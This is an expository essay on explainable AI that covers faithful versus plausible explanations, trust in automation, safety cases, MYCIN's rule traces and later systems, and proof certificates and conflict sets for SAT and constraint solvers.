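# Explaining what AI systems decide and what resources they use, and when that justifies trust

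## What is being explained, and what trust requires

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with their decisions. It goes back to expert systems, early programs that gave advice by applying rules collected from human specialists. Interest then slowed, but returned as machine learning spread. Part of the present demand is legal. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, cites American credit-reporting law and European data-protection law, both of which require some information about the reasoning behind decisions. The rest of the demand is based on the hypothesis that people who can understand a system are better equipped to trust it, which is roughly how Miller (2017)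 puts it in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work in philosophy and the social sciences.

People trust systems they misunderstand, and someone who understands a system well may conclude that it deserves no trust.

### Rules and weights

Suppose a loan applicant earns 30,000 a year, owes 15,000 and has lived at the same address for two years. One program applies a single rule, refusing anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of yearly income. This applicant's debts are 50 per cent of income, so the lender refuses the loan. Another program computes a score by multiplying income by 0.8, debt by −1.1 and years at the address by 0.1, with income and debt in tens of thousands, and adding the results. It approves anyone who scores at least 1. This applicant scores 2.4 − 1.65 + 0.2 = 0.95, so the lender again refuses the loan.

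The rule is a very small symbolic system, one that reasons with explicit rules, facts or constraints that a person can read. The score is a rudimentary sub-symbolic system, whose behaviour depends on learned numbers. In *Intersymbolic AI*, Platzer (2024) distinguishes the two by whether their building blocks have meaning. Those of symbolic AI each mean something, while those of sub-symbolic AI do not, even though the whole has a useful effect. Somebody chose the rule's figure of 40 per cent and can defend it, but if the score's 0.8 came from fitting the formula to past loans, nobody chose it.

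This particular score is still easy to read, because each weight belongs to a named input, and such models sit awkwardly on the border. Logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, counts as symbolic by the test of explainability and as sub-symbolic by the test of how it represents knowledge, as *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* (2025) points out. A neural network is a clearer case. It stacks many weighted sums in layers, each of which computes

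$$x_{\text{next}} = f(Ax + b)$$

where x is the list of numbers coming from the layer before, A holds the weights, b holds fixed offsets and f is a simple non-linear function, of which a threshold is the crudest example. Training adjusts A and b until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone can follow the arithmetic of a layer. What a single weight in the middle of the network means is another matter, and Platzer put the largest language models of 2024 at up to a trillion weights.

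A system can have readable parts and still be wrong. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that every model leaves something out, so an inference can follow correctly from the model and still be false in the world. The loan rule, for example, treats a debt due next week the same as one due in twenty years, and reasoning with the rule cannot recover the difference. Symbolic systems are also brittle when information is missing and can need impractical amounts of computation in complex settings, which is why *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) favours hybrids of symbolic and neural methods. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a survey from Ericsson's research arm, add that being symbolic is not enough to make a system explainable. That seems right, because a person can understand one rule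 at a glance but not how ten thousand rules interact.

### Two meanings of resource use

Čyras and colleagues use an imagined telephone network to show how the kinds of system work together. The operator has promised a customer that delay on a video service will never exceed 25 milliseconds. A learned model predicts the delay over about the next 20 minutes. If it predicts a longer delay than promised, a rule-based program looks for the cause, such as a congested port. A constraint solver, a program that searches for a solution meeting a list of requirements, then looks for another route, and a planner works out the steps for moving the traffic.

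Network capacity is an allocated resource here, meaning that it is scarce and the system distributes it, so giving more to one customer can leave less for another. Computational effort is what the system uses to reach an answer, measured in time, memory, processing steps or tokens (the words and parts of words that language models read and write, and that providers bill for). For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world chess champion by searching many moves ahead, which took computational effort but allocated nothing to anyone.

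An explanation of one kind of resource use doesn't cover the other. The solver might find an excellent route but take an hour to do it, long after the video has frozen. Systems also differ in what they use computation for. According to Sun, classical symbolic programs use much of it to reason over a simple model, while today's large learned models use much of it to build a rich representation during training. Measuring how long a neural network takes to produce one answer therefore misses the computation used to train it.

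### What counts as an explanation

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Miller defines it more narrowly, as an answer to a why-question, and this definition is more useful for single decisions. Miller also describes explaining as a social act, in which the explainer fits the answer to what a particular person already knows.

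A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the whole system. In the loan score, the weight of −1.1 is part of a global explanation, since it describes how debt lowers every applicant's score. The product −1.65 is part of a local explanation, since it is the amount by which debt changed this applicant's score. A refused applicant mostly wants local explanations. An inspector who suspects that the lender treats some group badly needs a global explanation, because they could read a thousand sensible refusal letters without finding the pattern.

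Miller's survey finds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. They rarely ask for all the causes of an event. Miller adopts the terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for what the person expected instead. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door shut. It is a poor answer if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well. The refused applicant may likewise be asking "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", "Why did you refuse me when my neighbour got a loan?" or "Why did you refuse me when you approved me last year?", and the lender owes a different answer to each.

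Contrasts also make explaining easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs, without the wings or eyes. Čyras and colleagues describe a procedure for allocations. If someone asks why the planner sends traffic through a certain data centre, one can have the planner produce a plan that avoids it and compare the two plans on some measure the operator cares about. But a contrast does not always single out one answer. Our applicant missed the threshold by 0.05, and about 625 more income, about 455 less debt or another six months at the address would each have closed the gap, so somebody has to choose which of these answers to give.

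Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people also ask plain questions of fact, typically out of curiosity, and that these require an unbroken causal story. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that causal explanation is always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for contrasts if it were. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations for AI decisions, because they address one case and are simpler to produce than an account of the whole model. For someone who has received a refusal letter, those practical advantages are probably reason enough to use them.

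An explanation may give understanding without certainty, whereas a proof guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. For example, "if it rains, the road is wet" and "the road is not wet" together imply that it is not raining. Platzer notes that this inference holds whatever one means by a wet road. The proof does not guarantee that the camera judged the road correctly. Platzer calls logic self-explanatory, which is fair for a two-line proof, but a proof so long that no one will read it gives certainty without much understanding.

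### Faithful and plausible

A lender that uses the score could send letters quoting the 40 per cent rule. The letters would read well, and for the first applicant the rule gives the same decision as the score. Suppose another applicant earns 20,000, owes 10,000 and has also been at one address for two years. The lender writes that debts above 8,000 are too high. The applicant pays off 2,000, applies again, scores 0.92, and gets another refusal.

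The letter is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but not faithful, meaning that it does not describe what produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to distinguish strictly between these two properties. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but false may be the worst case. Developers can easily build systems that produce such explanations by accident, for example by training a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, which it learns to imitate.

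Neither users' ratings of an explanation nor their improved performance with it can establish that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this display than without it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

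Researchers can learn more by testing the model itself. They can delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. If the explanation is a simple model built to imitate the complex one (a surrogate model), they can measure how often the two agree, which is called fidelity. But two models can reach the same outputs in different ways, so agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and propose asking how faithful it is, for which inputs and for which task. A faithful explanation does not show that the decision was right, and critics often need a faithful explanation of a bad decision.

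Sun takes a more relaxed view, arguing that people need explanations to provide meaning, not to expose every internal computation. This works for rules imposed from outside, such as a speed limit, because an inspector can compare the behaviour with the rule and ignore the mechanism. It works badly for the refusal letter, which is presented as an account of what caused the refusal.

### Trust, and when it is warranted

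The standard account of trust in machines, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine, since an operator may trust an autopilot and have no time to switch it on. People can trust and rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call such over-reliance misuse and such under-reliance disuse, and they propose to remedy both with trust that matches what the machine can do.

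Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in terms of a contract, a stated behaviour that the person expects of the system. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a prediction program because its screens look polished. A well-funded project may have both good screens and good predictions, so the user may never be let down, but the trust is still unwarranted because it would persist if someone ruined the predictions. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If their trust doesn't change, it didn't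 depend on how trustworthy the system was.

Trust in an AI system can be warranted by its reasoning or by its track record. Trusting its reasoning requires understanding how the system works and having some idea of what good reasoning in the field looks like. A layperson gains little from a readable medical decision tree because they don't know what good medical reasoning looks like. Trusting a system's record means trusting the tests behind it. Platzer describes an image classifier trained to recognise rain from photographs in which all the rainy scenes are at night. The classifier may have learned to recognise night instead, and test photographs from the same collection won't expose the mistake because it will still score very well on them.

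Explanations can help even with a poor system. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues imagine a credit model that is right only half the time, but more often for some groups of applicants than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern shows the loan officer when to rely on the model. By the same logic, a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust in it. In practice, explanations do not always lead people to rely on AI more appropriately. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

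### Arguing for a claim

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to show that a system is safe enough for a given use before anyone relies on it. They do this with an assurance case, which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes as an auditable argument that uses evidence to support a claim in a particular context. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, distinguish its parts. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The evidence can include test results, data and proofs. The argument, which is the part people most easily skip, is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

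The lender might claim that it never refuses anyone whose debts are within 40 per cent of income. If it uses the rule, the evidence is the rule's text and a check that the running program applies only that rule, and the claim follows by deduction. If it uses the score, the claim is false, because the applicant with 20,000 of income and 8,000 of debt was refused. If it uses a large neural network, it might have only tests on a sample of applicants, and the argument would be statistical. Finding no such refusals in a given number of cases would suggest that they will be rare in similar cases in future. The separate claim that approved applicants repay needs repayment records, because reading the rule, however clear it is, doesn't support it.

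A claim also needs limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says it should specify the system version, tasks and operating conditions it covers, and the changes that would require a new check. These limits are harder to set for learned systems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues observe that developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and that an outside supplier may update the model without telling the organisation that made the claim.

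Four questions follow for any system that comes with an explanation:

1. What did someone explain, and how did they produce the explanation?
2. Is the explanation faithful?
3. Did it change what people did?
4. Which claim about the system does it support?

In the loan example, the lender explains one refusal by quoting its rule. This explanation is faithful as long as the program runs that rule, and it has an effect if the applicant pays off 3,000 and applies again. It supports the claim that the lender applies its rule consistently, but it doesn't show whether 40 per cent is a sensible threshold.

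## MYCIN: a medical program that could show its rules

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A team at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor answered the program's questions about a patient, and the program listed the organisms that might be responsible and recommended drugs. It often had to do this before the laboratory had identified the organism.

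MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*. Since a person could read every rule, the designers hoped that a doctor could also follow the program's reasoning.

### From the treatment back to the questions

Every consultation starts from a single rule, RULE092. If the patient has an organism that needs treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that the laboratory hasn't found, the program should compile a list of suitable drugs and choose the best. At the start, the program has no information to test these conditions, so it looks for rules that could settle them. Under RULE090, an organism needs treatment if it is causing significant disease. Under RULE038, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. The program has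 no rule for determining where the sample was taken, so it prompts the doctor to enter the site.

This procedure, known as backward chaining, begins with a goal and works back through the rules that could establish it until it reaches facts that someone has to supply. MYCIN asks for laboratory results straight away and turns to its rules only if the doctor doesn't have them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, it tries the rules first. Its search is also exhaustive. To check whether a case of meningitis is bacterial, it tries every rule about the type of meningitis, including those for viral and fungal forms.

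### WHY and HOW

The explanations grew out of a debugging tool. Members of the project recount in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in Lisp, a programming language. The team realised that showing the rule in English would tell a doctor why the program was asking its question. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY, which a doctor could repeat to trace the reasoning up towards the main goal, and added HOW, which traced it back down.

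*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and it prints RULE037. It lists three conditions as already established: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test that divides bacteria into two groups), rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The condition still open is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that is also true, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

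A second WHY moves up one level, and the program explains that the category matters because RULE003 uses it to work out the organism's identity. The doctor then moves down a level, using HOW to ask how the program concluded that the organism is facultative. The program cites RULE027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the doctor asks the same about the staining result, the program replies that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11.

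These answers come from a reasoning trace, the recorded sequence of steps that led to a conclusion. MYCIN stores its trace as a tree of goals. Under each goal, it records which rules it tried, whether they succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. The recorded failures let it explain why it did *not* do something. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a session in which a doctor asks whether MYCIN considered that the patient might be taking steroids. MYCIN names the rule that would have used this fact and the condition in that rule that was already false.

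The trace is faithful almost by construction, because the program translates the same rule that it runs. It has an English template for each of the 60 or so building blocks of the rules, so nobody writes a separate explanation that could fail to match the rule. The exception is the interpreter, the part of the program that decides which rule to try next. Scott and colleagues did not have the program read the interpreter's code. Instead, programmers wrote what they knew about the interpreter into the explanation routines by hand, so anyone who changed it without updating those routines could have made the explanations false. Apart from that, a trace is good evidence, but only that this recommendation followed from these rules and these answers.

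### What the numbers mean

The 0.8 in RULE037 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports a statement. A value of +1 means the statement is known to be true, −1 means it is known to be false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence for and against it balances. The expert who supplied a rule also supplied its certainty factor.

All of a rule's conditions must hold, so MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among them and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. In the consultation above, the program was 0.8 certain that the organism was facultative. Suppose the other three conditions were certain. RULE037 would then support the Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of

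$$\min(1,\ 1,\ 0.8,\ 1) \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

Now suppose that another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5. MYCIN combines two positive factors a and b as

$$a + b(1-a) = 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.82$$

The new evidence halves the remaining gap to certainty. The total can never exceed 1, and it is the same whichever rule is applied first.

Doctors could see such totals build up. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the certainty that an organism is *E. coli* is 0.47 after one rule, 0.55 after another and 0.74 after RULE003. The display gives only the running total, but by the formula, RULE003 must have contributed about 0.42, because 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 is roughly 0.74.

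The 0.74 is a certainty factor, not a 74 per cent chance. Doctors who were unsure of an answer could attach a whole number from −10 to 10 to it, and Shortliffe chose whole numbers partly to discourage comparison with probabilities. Clancey adds that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix likelihood with a judgement of harms and benefits. A high factor might therefore mean that an organism is common, or that missing it would be dangerous. The trace shows the number accurately, but a doctor can't tell from it which of these the number reflects.

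### Testing the prescriptions

The team tested the quality of MYCIN's advice separately. In 1979 Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, reported a blinded comparison with human prescribers. A physician unfamiliar with how MYCIN handled meningitis selected ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

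Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, which were presented in random order and a standard format. They didn't know who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it was equivalent to what they would have prescribed or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
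|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, against 50 out of 80 for the best faculty specialist. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the evaluators rated all ten prescribers equally. This alone doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists, because the student's low score also contributed to the difference. The treating doctors also covered every treatable organism, but they tended to prescribe several broad antibiotics at once, while MYCIN was more selective.

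The experts disagreed among themselves, which helps explain why MYCIN scored only 65 per cent. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so no prescriber could have satisfied them all.

The study is decent evidence that MYCIN chose drugs for hard meningitis cases about as well as specialists did, although ten cases is a small number. It provides no evidence about the explanations, because the evaluators saw prescriptions and never typed WHY. A version of MYCIN without any explanation commands would have scored the same. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising doctors would accept the program and whether patients would benefit. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mentions a later survey of 200 physicians, which found that good explanations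 were their most important requirement for such a program. What doctors said they wanted may differ from what would have improved their decisions.

### The reasons behind the rules

Clancey had trouble using the explanations to teach medical students. One of MYCIN's rules advises against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975, soon after joining the project, about why this simple rule was so hard to understand.

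The rule exists because tetracycline builds up in a child's developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN does not contain this reason. A student who asks about the advice can get only the numbered rule. A doctor who knows the reason can weigh discoloured teeth against a life-threatening infection, instead of simply obeying or ignoring the rule. Clancey observes that experts break rules in unusual cases because they can reason about the justification. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) found a similar gap in a rule that pairs the antibiotic carbenicillin with another type of drug. The rule omits the reason, which is that the two work better together against certain serious infections.

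The right amount of justification isn't obvious, since one could go on to explain how the drug binds in growing bone, then the chemistry of the binding, and eventually the physics. Clancey suggests stopping at something the listener already accepts, such as that black teeth are undesirable. But a satisfying justification can be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that account, though it remains a good way to remember the rule. Adding justifications therefore allows explanations that are plausible but not faithful, which the bare trace had largely prevented.

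The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. When several rules are relevant to a goal, MYCIN tries them in numerical order, so it often asks one question before another because the first question's rule has a lower number. But the order of conditions inside a rule usually reflects a choice by its author. The rule about alcoholism first checks that the infection is meningitis, later that it is bacterial, then that the patient is over 17, and only then whether the patient is an alcoholic. The author included the age condition to spare the doctor a pointless question about a child, not as evidence of infection. Yet MYCIN prints it in the same form as the medical evidence. The trace shows the sequence in which the program used its effort and the doctor's time, but not the reasons for that sequence, which MYCIN has no record of.

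### Adding strategy and justification

Clancey and colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's rule base into a program called NEOMYCIN, which stores its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical knowledge. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a strategy of 30 tasks and 74 "metarules", rules about what to do next, none of which mentions medicine. For instance, one metarule has the program ask about any feature that would describe a new finding more fully.

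In a sample consultation, a patient has a headache and the program asks how severe it is. When the doctor types WHY, the program replies that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received and develop its list of possible diagnoses, and that severity is a characteristic of headaches. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up its plan and replies that the headache is a new finding, and that it considers new findings thoroughly. MYCIN would have answered with a medical rule at each step.

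NEOMYCIN's explanations of its strategy had a gap wherever ordinary code still decided what to do next, so the team rewrote two low-level functions as tasks and metarules. Even then, the program could not justify the metarules or explain their order, so a persistent questioner would still reach questions it could not answer, though at a higher level. Trials also suggested that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy.

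William Swartout's XPLAIN dealt with the missing justifications. As Hasling and colleagues describe it, XPLAIN builds a consultation program from a field's general principles and constraints and records how it did so, which lets the finished program refer to those principles in its explanations. If someone had built MYCIN this way, the tetracycline rule might have come from a principle about avoiding drugs that cause lasting harm and a fact about children's teeth, and the program could have given both to a doctor who asked about the rule.

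Clancey tried something similar on a small scale, with a program that restated the 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For alcoholism, it explained that organisms from the mouth and throat can reach an alcoholic patient's lungs, and that the patient's defences are weakened.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared all three kinds of explanation in a laboratory experiment. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered a trace, a justification or an account of strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their beliefs the most. This fits Clancey's diagnosis of what the rules were missing. But a persuasive justification can also persuade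 people to accept a wrong conclusion. In a 2020 survey of the field, Čyras and colleagues reported that critics still found justification inadequate in symbolic systems, long after XPLAIN.

### Explaining a negative answer

Programs in MYCIN's tradition, such as s(CASP), are still in use. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose s(CASP) as a basis for trustworthy AI in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that handles general rules with exceptions. Like MYCIN, it works backwards from a question. It justifies every answer and can display the justification in ordinary English or as a web page that the reader can explore branch by branch.

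Under two rules from the paper, a bird flies unless it is abnormal, and a penguin is abnormal. If someone asks whether Tweety the bird flies, the answer is yes, because Tweety is a bird and nothing makes it abnormal. If someone asks whether Pengu the penguin flies, the attempt to prove it fails, and s(CASP) returns a proof that Pengu does not fly because penguins are abnormal. MYCIN could report which condition had blocked a rule, whereas s(CASP) gives a separate proof for a negative answer. It also distinguishes between having no proof that something is true and having a proof that it is false. A refused loan applicant would care about that difference, since "we could not establish that you will repay" is a much weaker statement than "we have established that you won't".

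Tudor and colleagues list applications including advice on managing chronic heart failure. They also describe chatbots in which a language model turns a person's words into facts for s(CASP) to reason with. The justification covers only the reasoning after this translation, so if the language model mistranslates the person's words, the mistake appears in the justification tree as an ordinary fact.

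### Errors a trace leaves hidden

If an expert had typed 3 instead of 8 as the age limit in the tetracycline rule, MYCIN would have prescribed the drug to a five-year-old whenever it otherwise seemed the best choice. A doctor who displayed the rule would recognise the mistake only if they already knew the correct limit. The team used traces to debug the rules, and they worked well for experts, but the doctors who most needed MYCIN's advice were the least able to check it this way.

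Missing rules are worse, because a trace can't include a rule that nobody wrote. With only the two rules about birds, s(CASP) would conclude that an ostrich flies, and its complete justification would be that the ostrich is a bird and nothing makes it abnormal. Even a machine-checkable proof would guarantee only that this conclusion follows from the rules.

The number of rules also makes MYCIN's reasoning hard to follow. WHY and HOW display a few rules at a time, and Wallis and Shortliffe point out that a user who wanted the overall reasoning would have to call up every rule the program had used, which would still cover only one patient. Almost 500 rules make roughly 125,000 pairs, any of which might interact in a case that nobody has tried. Clancey reports that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify, although they could read each one in English.

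## Solvers that prove there is no solution

A doctor using MYCIN could read the rules behind a recommendation, but a constraint solver can take millions of steps to reach an answer, and nobody reads them. If the solver finds a solution, anyone can check it against the user's requirements. If it answers that none exists, the user has nothing to check. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) mentions numerous reports of solvers giving wrong answers.

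### Dividing 7,825 numbers into two groups

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but not those from 1 to 7,825.

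They expressed the question as a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. The triple 3, 4, 5 contributes two clauses:

$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \land (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_5)$$

The first clause requires at least one of the three numbers to be in the first group, and the second requires at least one to be in the second group. The formula for 7,825 has 18,944 clauses and 6,494 variables, so the number of possible divisions has almost 2,000 digits.

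The researchers first made the formula smaller. If a number belongs to only one triple, they can always place it so that it splits the triple between the two groups, so they removed the triple. They also put 2,520, which occurs in the most triples, in the first group. This doesn't affect whether a solution exists, because the two groups are interchangeable.

A program then split the problem into a million cases by repeatedly picking a number and considering each group it could go in. Each case fixed the groups of between 12 and 49 numbers. The program split these cases again into billions of smaller ones, and a solver showed that every one was impossible. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or roughly two days on 800 processors.

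### Logging a proof and checking it

The solver used conflict-driven clause learning, the most common modern method. Such a solver gives a variable a trial value and follows the consequences. If a clause has only one option left, that option must hold, which may leave another clause with only one option, and so on. When two clauses force opposite values on the same variable, which is called a conflict, the solver identifies the trial values that caused it and adds a new clause that forbids that combination.

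These learned clauses make up most of a proof certificate, a record of a solver's reasoning that a small independent program can check step by step. Take the formula

$$(a \lor b) \land (a \lor \lnot b) \land (\lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$$

A certificate for it needs only two lines. The first is the clause "a", and the second is the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check the first line, the checker sets a to false. The formula's first clause then forces b to be true and its second forces b to be false, so a must be true. With a true, the last two clauses force opposite values on c, so the formula has no solution. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found "a" or how many dead ends it met.

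Heule and colleagues used a format called DRAT, which also accepts some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. Putting 2,520 in the first group is one such step. The full certificate also had to show that the million cases together covered every possibility. It took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte list of the cases. Anyone can use the list to regenerate the full certificate in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in about 16,000 more.

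If a bug makes the solver log a false step, the checker rejects the proof. A faulty solver can leave the user without an answer, but the user gets a false "no solution" only if the checker is faulty too. Since checkers are small, researchers can prove them correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the Pythagorean result with a formally verified checker. This check took 2,608 processor days, longer than the original search.

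This makes it reasonable to use solvers that nobody would otherwise trust. For *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI coding agent write separate solvers for 189 families of SAT problem, at an average of $37 each. A solver built from more than a hundred of their prototypes won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition. Nobody has to read the nearly 500,000 lines of generated code, because a verified checker tests each answer.

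Checking proofs takes time, however. The specialised solvers scored about 12 times better than the best of four recent competition winners, but only 5 times better when checking time was included. On one family of problems, a 917-fold advantage became a clear loss because the solver had found proofs that were quick to write but slow to check. Green and colleagues add that real systems often run their solvers without logging proofs, so users have to trust the solver.

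### Certificates that can count

Counting arguments can be hard to express as proofs made of clauses. For example, four pigeons don't fit into three holes with one pigeon per hole, but the standard kind of clause proof of this becomes exponentially long as the numbers grow. VeriPB, a newer format, uses inequalities between weighted sums of variables that are 0 or 1. A solver can add these inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, or divide them by positive whole numbers and round.

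*PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) gives a packing problem that shows why rounding helps. Twelve items, of sizes 10, 9, 8, 8, 6, 5 and six 4s, must fit into five boxes of capacity 14. The items add up to 70, exactly the total capacity, so comparing totals doesn't rule out a solution. If sizes and capacities are instead measured in units of 4, rounded down, each box holds 3 units, for a total of 15. The four largest items take 2 units each and the other eight take 1 each, for a total of 16, so the items don't fit. The VeriPB certificate for this short argument has 687 lines.

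The same approach can show that a solution is the best possible. As *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) explains, the solver logs the solution it has found and then adds the requirement that the next one be better. If this leads to a contradiction, the logged solution was optimal. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) uses a shared logging interface to extend VeriPB logging to an optimiser in which two solvers cooperate. Constraint programming solvers, which directly accept requirements such as "these numbers must all differ", now have proof formats too. In one that Bleukx and colleagues use, the proof records the constraint and the procedure behind each inference, so that a checker can repeat it.

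### Which requirements conflict

Suppose a clinic has three staff, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and its manager gives a solver six requirements for the weekend rota:

1. Two people work on Saturday.
2. Two people work on Sunday.
3. Nobody works both days.
4. Ana is off on Saturday.
5. Ben is off on Saturday.
6. Cleo works at least one day.

The solver reports that no rota is possible. A certificate would give the manager good reason to believe this, but little idea of what to change. A minimal conflict set would be more useful. This is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but can if any one is dropped. Requirements 1, 2 and 3 form such a set, because the weekend has four places to fill and only three people, who can each fill one. If the manager drops any one of these requirements, the other two can be met.

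Requirements 1, 4 and 5 form another, since they leave only Cleo for Saturday. A manager who saw only the first set might let people work both days and still have no rota. Dropping requirement 1 resolves both conflicts. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) makes the general point that finding a repair usually takes more than one minimal conflict set.

One way to find such a set is to remove each requirement in turn, run the solver, and put the requirement back only if the rest have become possible. This takes one run per requirement. QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, removes requirements in batches:

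1. Split the list in half and test the first half alone. If it already conflicts, discard the second half and search within the first.
2. Otherwise, hold the whole first half fixed and search the second half for a smallest necessary group, meaning one from which nothing more can go without ending the conflict.
3. Hold only that group fixed and search the first half in the same way.
4. Split each part again as needed, until only single requirements remain to be tested.

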